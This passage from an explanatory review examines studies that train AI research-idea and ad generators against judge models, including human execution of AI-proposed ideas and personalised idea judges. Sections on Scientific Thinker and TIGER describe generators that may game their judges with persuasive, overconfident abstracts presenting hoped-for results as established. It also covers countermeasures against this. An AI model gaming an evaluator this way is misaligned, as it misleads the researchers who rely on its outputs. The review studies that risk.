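The same three models decided all these comparisons by majority vote. They were independent in that they had no part in the training, but they received the same prompt the Judge had received during training, which asked which of two papers would have more citations, and they saw only the same titles and abstracts. If the Judge overrated proposals with confident abstracts, the three models may well have done so too. No human researchers rated the proposals in these tests, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that without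 experiments their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

They defend the three-model vote by noting that it judged 84.4% of the pairs of published papers correctly. That is a good result for papers, but it may not apply to proposals. A finished paper's abstract reports results from completed work, while a proposal's abstract can describe a result that nobody has obtained, and the prompt asked Thinker to write as if for a typical academic paper. Training a judge only on finished papers does little to teach it which promised results are realistic.

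They also repeated the training with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, never trained on citations, as the judge. The larger Thinker still beat its original version 73.0% of the time on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the newer set, so most of the improvement didn't depend on learning what scientists cite. Using the citation-trained judge raised those win rates by 8.5 and 12.5 points. This is evidence that a better judge can be a better trainer, although the win rates themselves come from other language models' judgments.

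### What happened when people carried out the ideas

The most direct way to test a research idea is to carry it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experienced researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea about prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The participants didn't know which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and then wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method.

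A group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. Other reviewers had already scored the same ideas as written proposals in an earlier study. The table shows the average scores before and after the work:

| Measure | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
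| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. Any tendency of reviewers to be harder on finished papers than on proposals would affect both groups, so it can't explain the difference. The AI ideas lost their lead and ended up slightly behind, though with only 43 projects the final gap could be due to chance. Neither group did well, since a score of 4 on this scale means rejection by a major conference.

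The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Reviewers who read the proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a study would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Reviewers who saw the results noticed when a method barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. Some AI proposals were also impractical. One relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and six called for human evaluation of the outputs, which the participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the main result.

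An idea's score as a proposal barely predicted its score as a finished project. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate positive correlation, but there is no sign of the strong one needed to judge projects by their proposals. Human experts gave these scores, so replacing Thinker's three AI evaluators with professors wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

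The ideas in this study came from a prompted system with no training on a judge's scores, so the results don't test Thinker. Thinker's ideas might hold up better when carried out, if citation records contain information about which kinds of project succeed, or worse, because training on verdicts about abstracts rewards proposals that sound successful. Finding out would require a similar experiment in which researchers carry out random samples of ideas from Thinker and from its untrained version.

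Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, report a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. They paired 26 research ideas that their authors had carried out with rewritten, untested versions. A judge that read only the texts preferred the untested version in ten of the pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. These choices weren't necessarily mistakes, because an untested version could still be the better idea. But the original versions had at least held up in experiments, and the judge had no way to take that into account.

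### Ideas for one particular researcher

Citations combine the opinions of a whole field, while a researcher choosing a project has personal interests. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate judge and generator for each of five "researchers", two PhD students and three language models. Each researcher rated 2,000 AI-written ideas, written in response to 400 real requests from users of a research tool. The judges trained on the two students' ratings agreed with them on 77% and 80% of new pairs of ideas.

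The judges trained on the language models' ratings did much worse at predicting the students' preferences, with accuracies between 46% and 67%. The two kinds of judge also received somewhat different information, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about any study in which language models alone decide whose research ideas are best.

To stop the generator from winning with persuasive wording, Gu and colleagues had another model rewrite every idea in neutral language before the judge scored it. A separate quality judge subtracted points for ideas that were impractical, repeated earlier work or presented hoped-for results as established. In comparisons decided by GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language models in the study, a version trained without the quality judge lost to the full version 69 times out of 76, and one trained without the personal judge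 lost 51 times.

The students then compared ideas from their own generators, each with 8 billion parameters, with ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One student preferred the personal generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other student did so in 17 of 30. The combined total is 36 of 60, and random choices would reach at least that total about 8% of the time. The result is encouraging for such a small model, but a larger test could still find no preference.

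These students had also supplied the ratings used to train the judges. That is appropriate here because the aim was to please these two people, though it would be a weakness for most purposes. If the students and their judges share a bias, such as overrating ideas that sound easier than they are, comparing more proposals won't reveal it. Nobody carried out these ideas either.

Gu and colleagues also provide a rare comparison between training and selection. The generator trained on Terra's preferences beat a single draft from the original model in 60 of 76 pairs. It also won 60 of 76 against the best of eight drafts, as chosen by the personal judge used in training. Training therefore seems to have achieved much more than selection. However, the quality judge was used only in training, and removing it hurt the results more than any other change, so the fairest comparison would let both judges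 choose among the eight drafts.

### Whether AI ideas resemble the ones researchers pursue

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked at the whole range of ideas that models produce instead of scoring ideas one at a time. They collected 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and, for each paper, identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine language models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed a new idea. Another model sorted the human and AI ideas by motivation and method, and its choices agreed closely with the researchers' on a sample of 150 papers.

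Connecting separate lines of work was the motivation for 47% to 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model, and 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of AI ideas and 5% of human ones. The published papers more often explained something puzzling, measured something new or examined a risk.

Some of this difference may come from the study's design. The prompt gave the models a few papers and told them to find gaps across them, which encourages ideas that connect the papers. The human ideas were also the final versions from finished projects. As Li and Chen point out, the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with, and a researcher's first thought after reading the same papers might also be to combine them. Still, the pattern held for every model tested. None of these models had been trained to generate ideas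 using a judge's scores, so the study can't show whether such training narrows the range of ideas. Chen and colleagues could test that by sorting Scientific Thinker's ideas the same way before and after training.

### Why advertising gave the clearest result

The systems that researchers trained on a judge's scores in these three fields differ in several ways at once:

| System | What it writes | Time until the real outcome is known | Who made the final check | Link between checker and judge |
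|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | Short ad texts based on the advertiser's own | Weeks | Facebook users | The judge learned from clicks on earlier ads |
| The office conversation model | Replies of a sentence or two | Seconds, with a live listener | An AI audience | The same model |
| Scientific Thinker | A title and abstract for a follow-up study | Years, for citations | Three language models | Different models with the same prompt |
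| TIGER | A research idea of a few paragraphs at most | Months of research | Two PhD students | The judges learned from their ratings |

AdLlama's ads, the office jokes and the research proposals were all short. Whether the text is the finished work matters more than its length. An ad or a short story is complete as written, which is one reason to trust the annotators who preferred the stories from Motwani and colleagues' trained story-writing model. A research abstract describes months of work that nobody has done yet, and most of what makes the idea good or bad will appear only during that work.

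AdLlama also stayed close to past examples. It rewrote existing text for a product someone else had chosen, and its judge had learned from millions of similar texts. A research idea should differ from earlier work in some important way, so a judge has to assess the part it has the fewest examples of. Jokes fall in between, because they use familiar forms but lose their effect with repetition.

Fast feedback lets developers notice when the judge is wrong. Meta could measure clicks within weeks, and Jiang and colleagues suggest using the results of AI-written ads to train the next version. Citations and film revenues take too long to accumulate to be useful in this way. But fast feedback helps only if developers use it. Larson could have asked people to read the conversations and say whether they laughed, which would have cost little compared with 43 research projects.

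Research might become more like advertising where experiments are cheap. Si and colleagues propose training judges on the results of past experiments instead of opinions about proposals, and having AI agents carry out new ideas. A computer can test an idea about prompting a language model, for example, so developers wouldn't have to wait to see whether anyone cites it. They could then reward a generator for ideas that worked, but would still have to decide which of those ideas were worth having.
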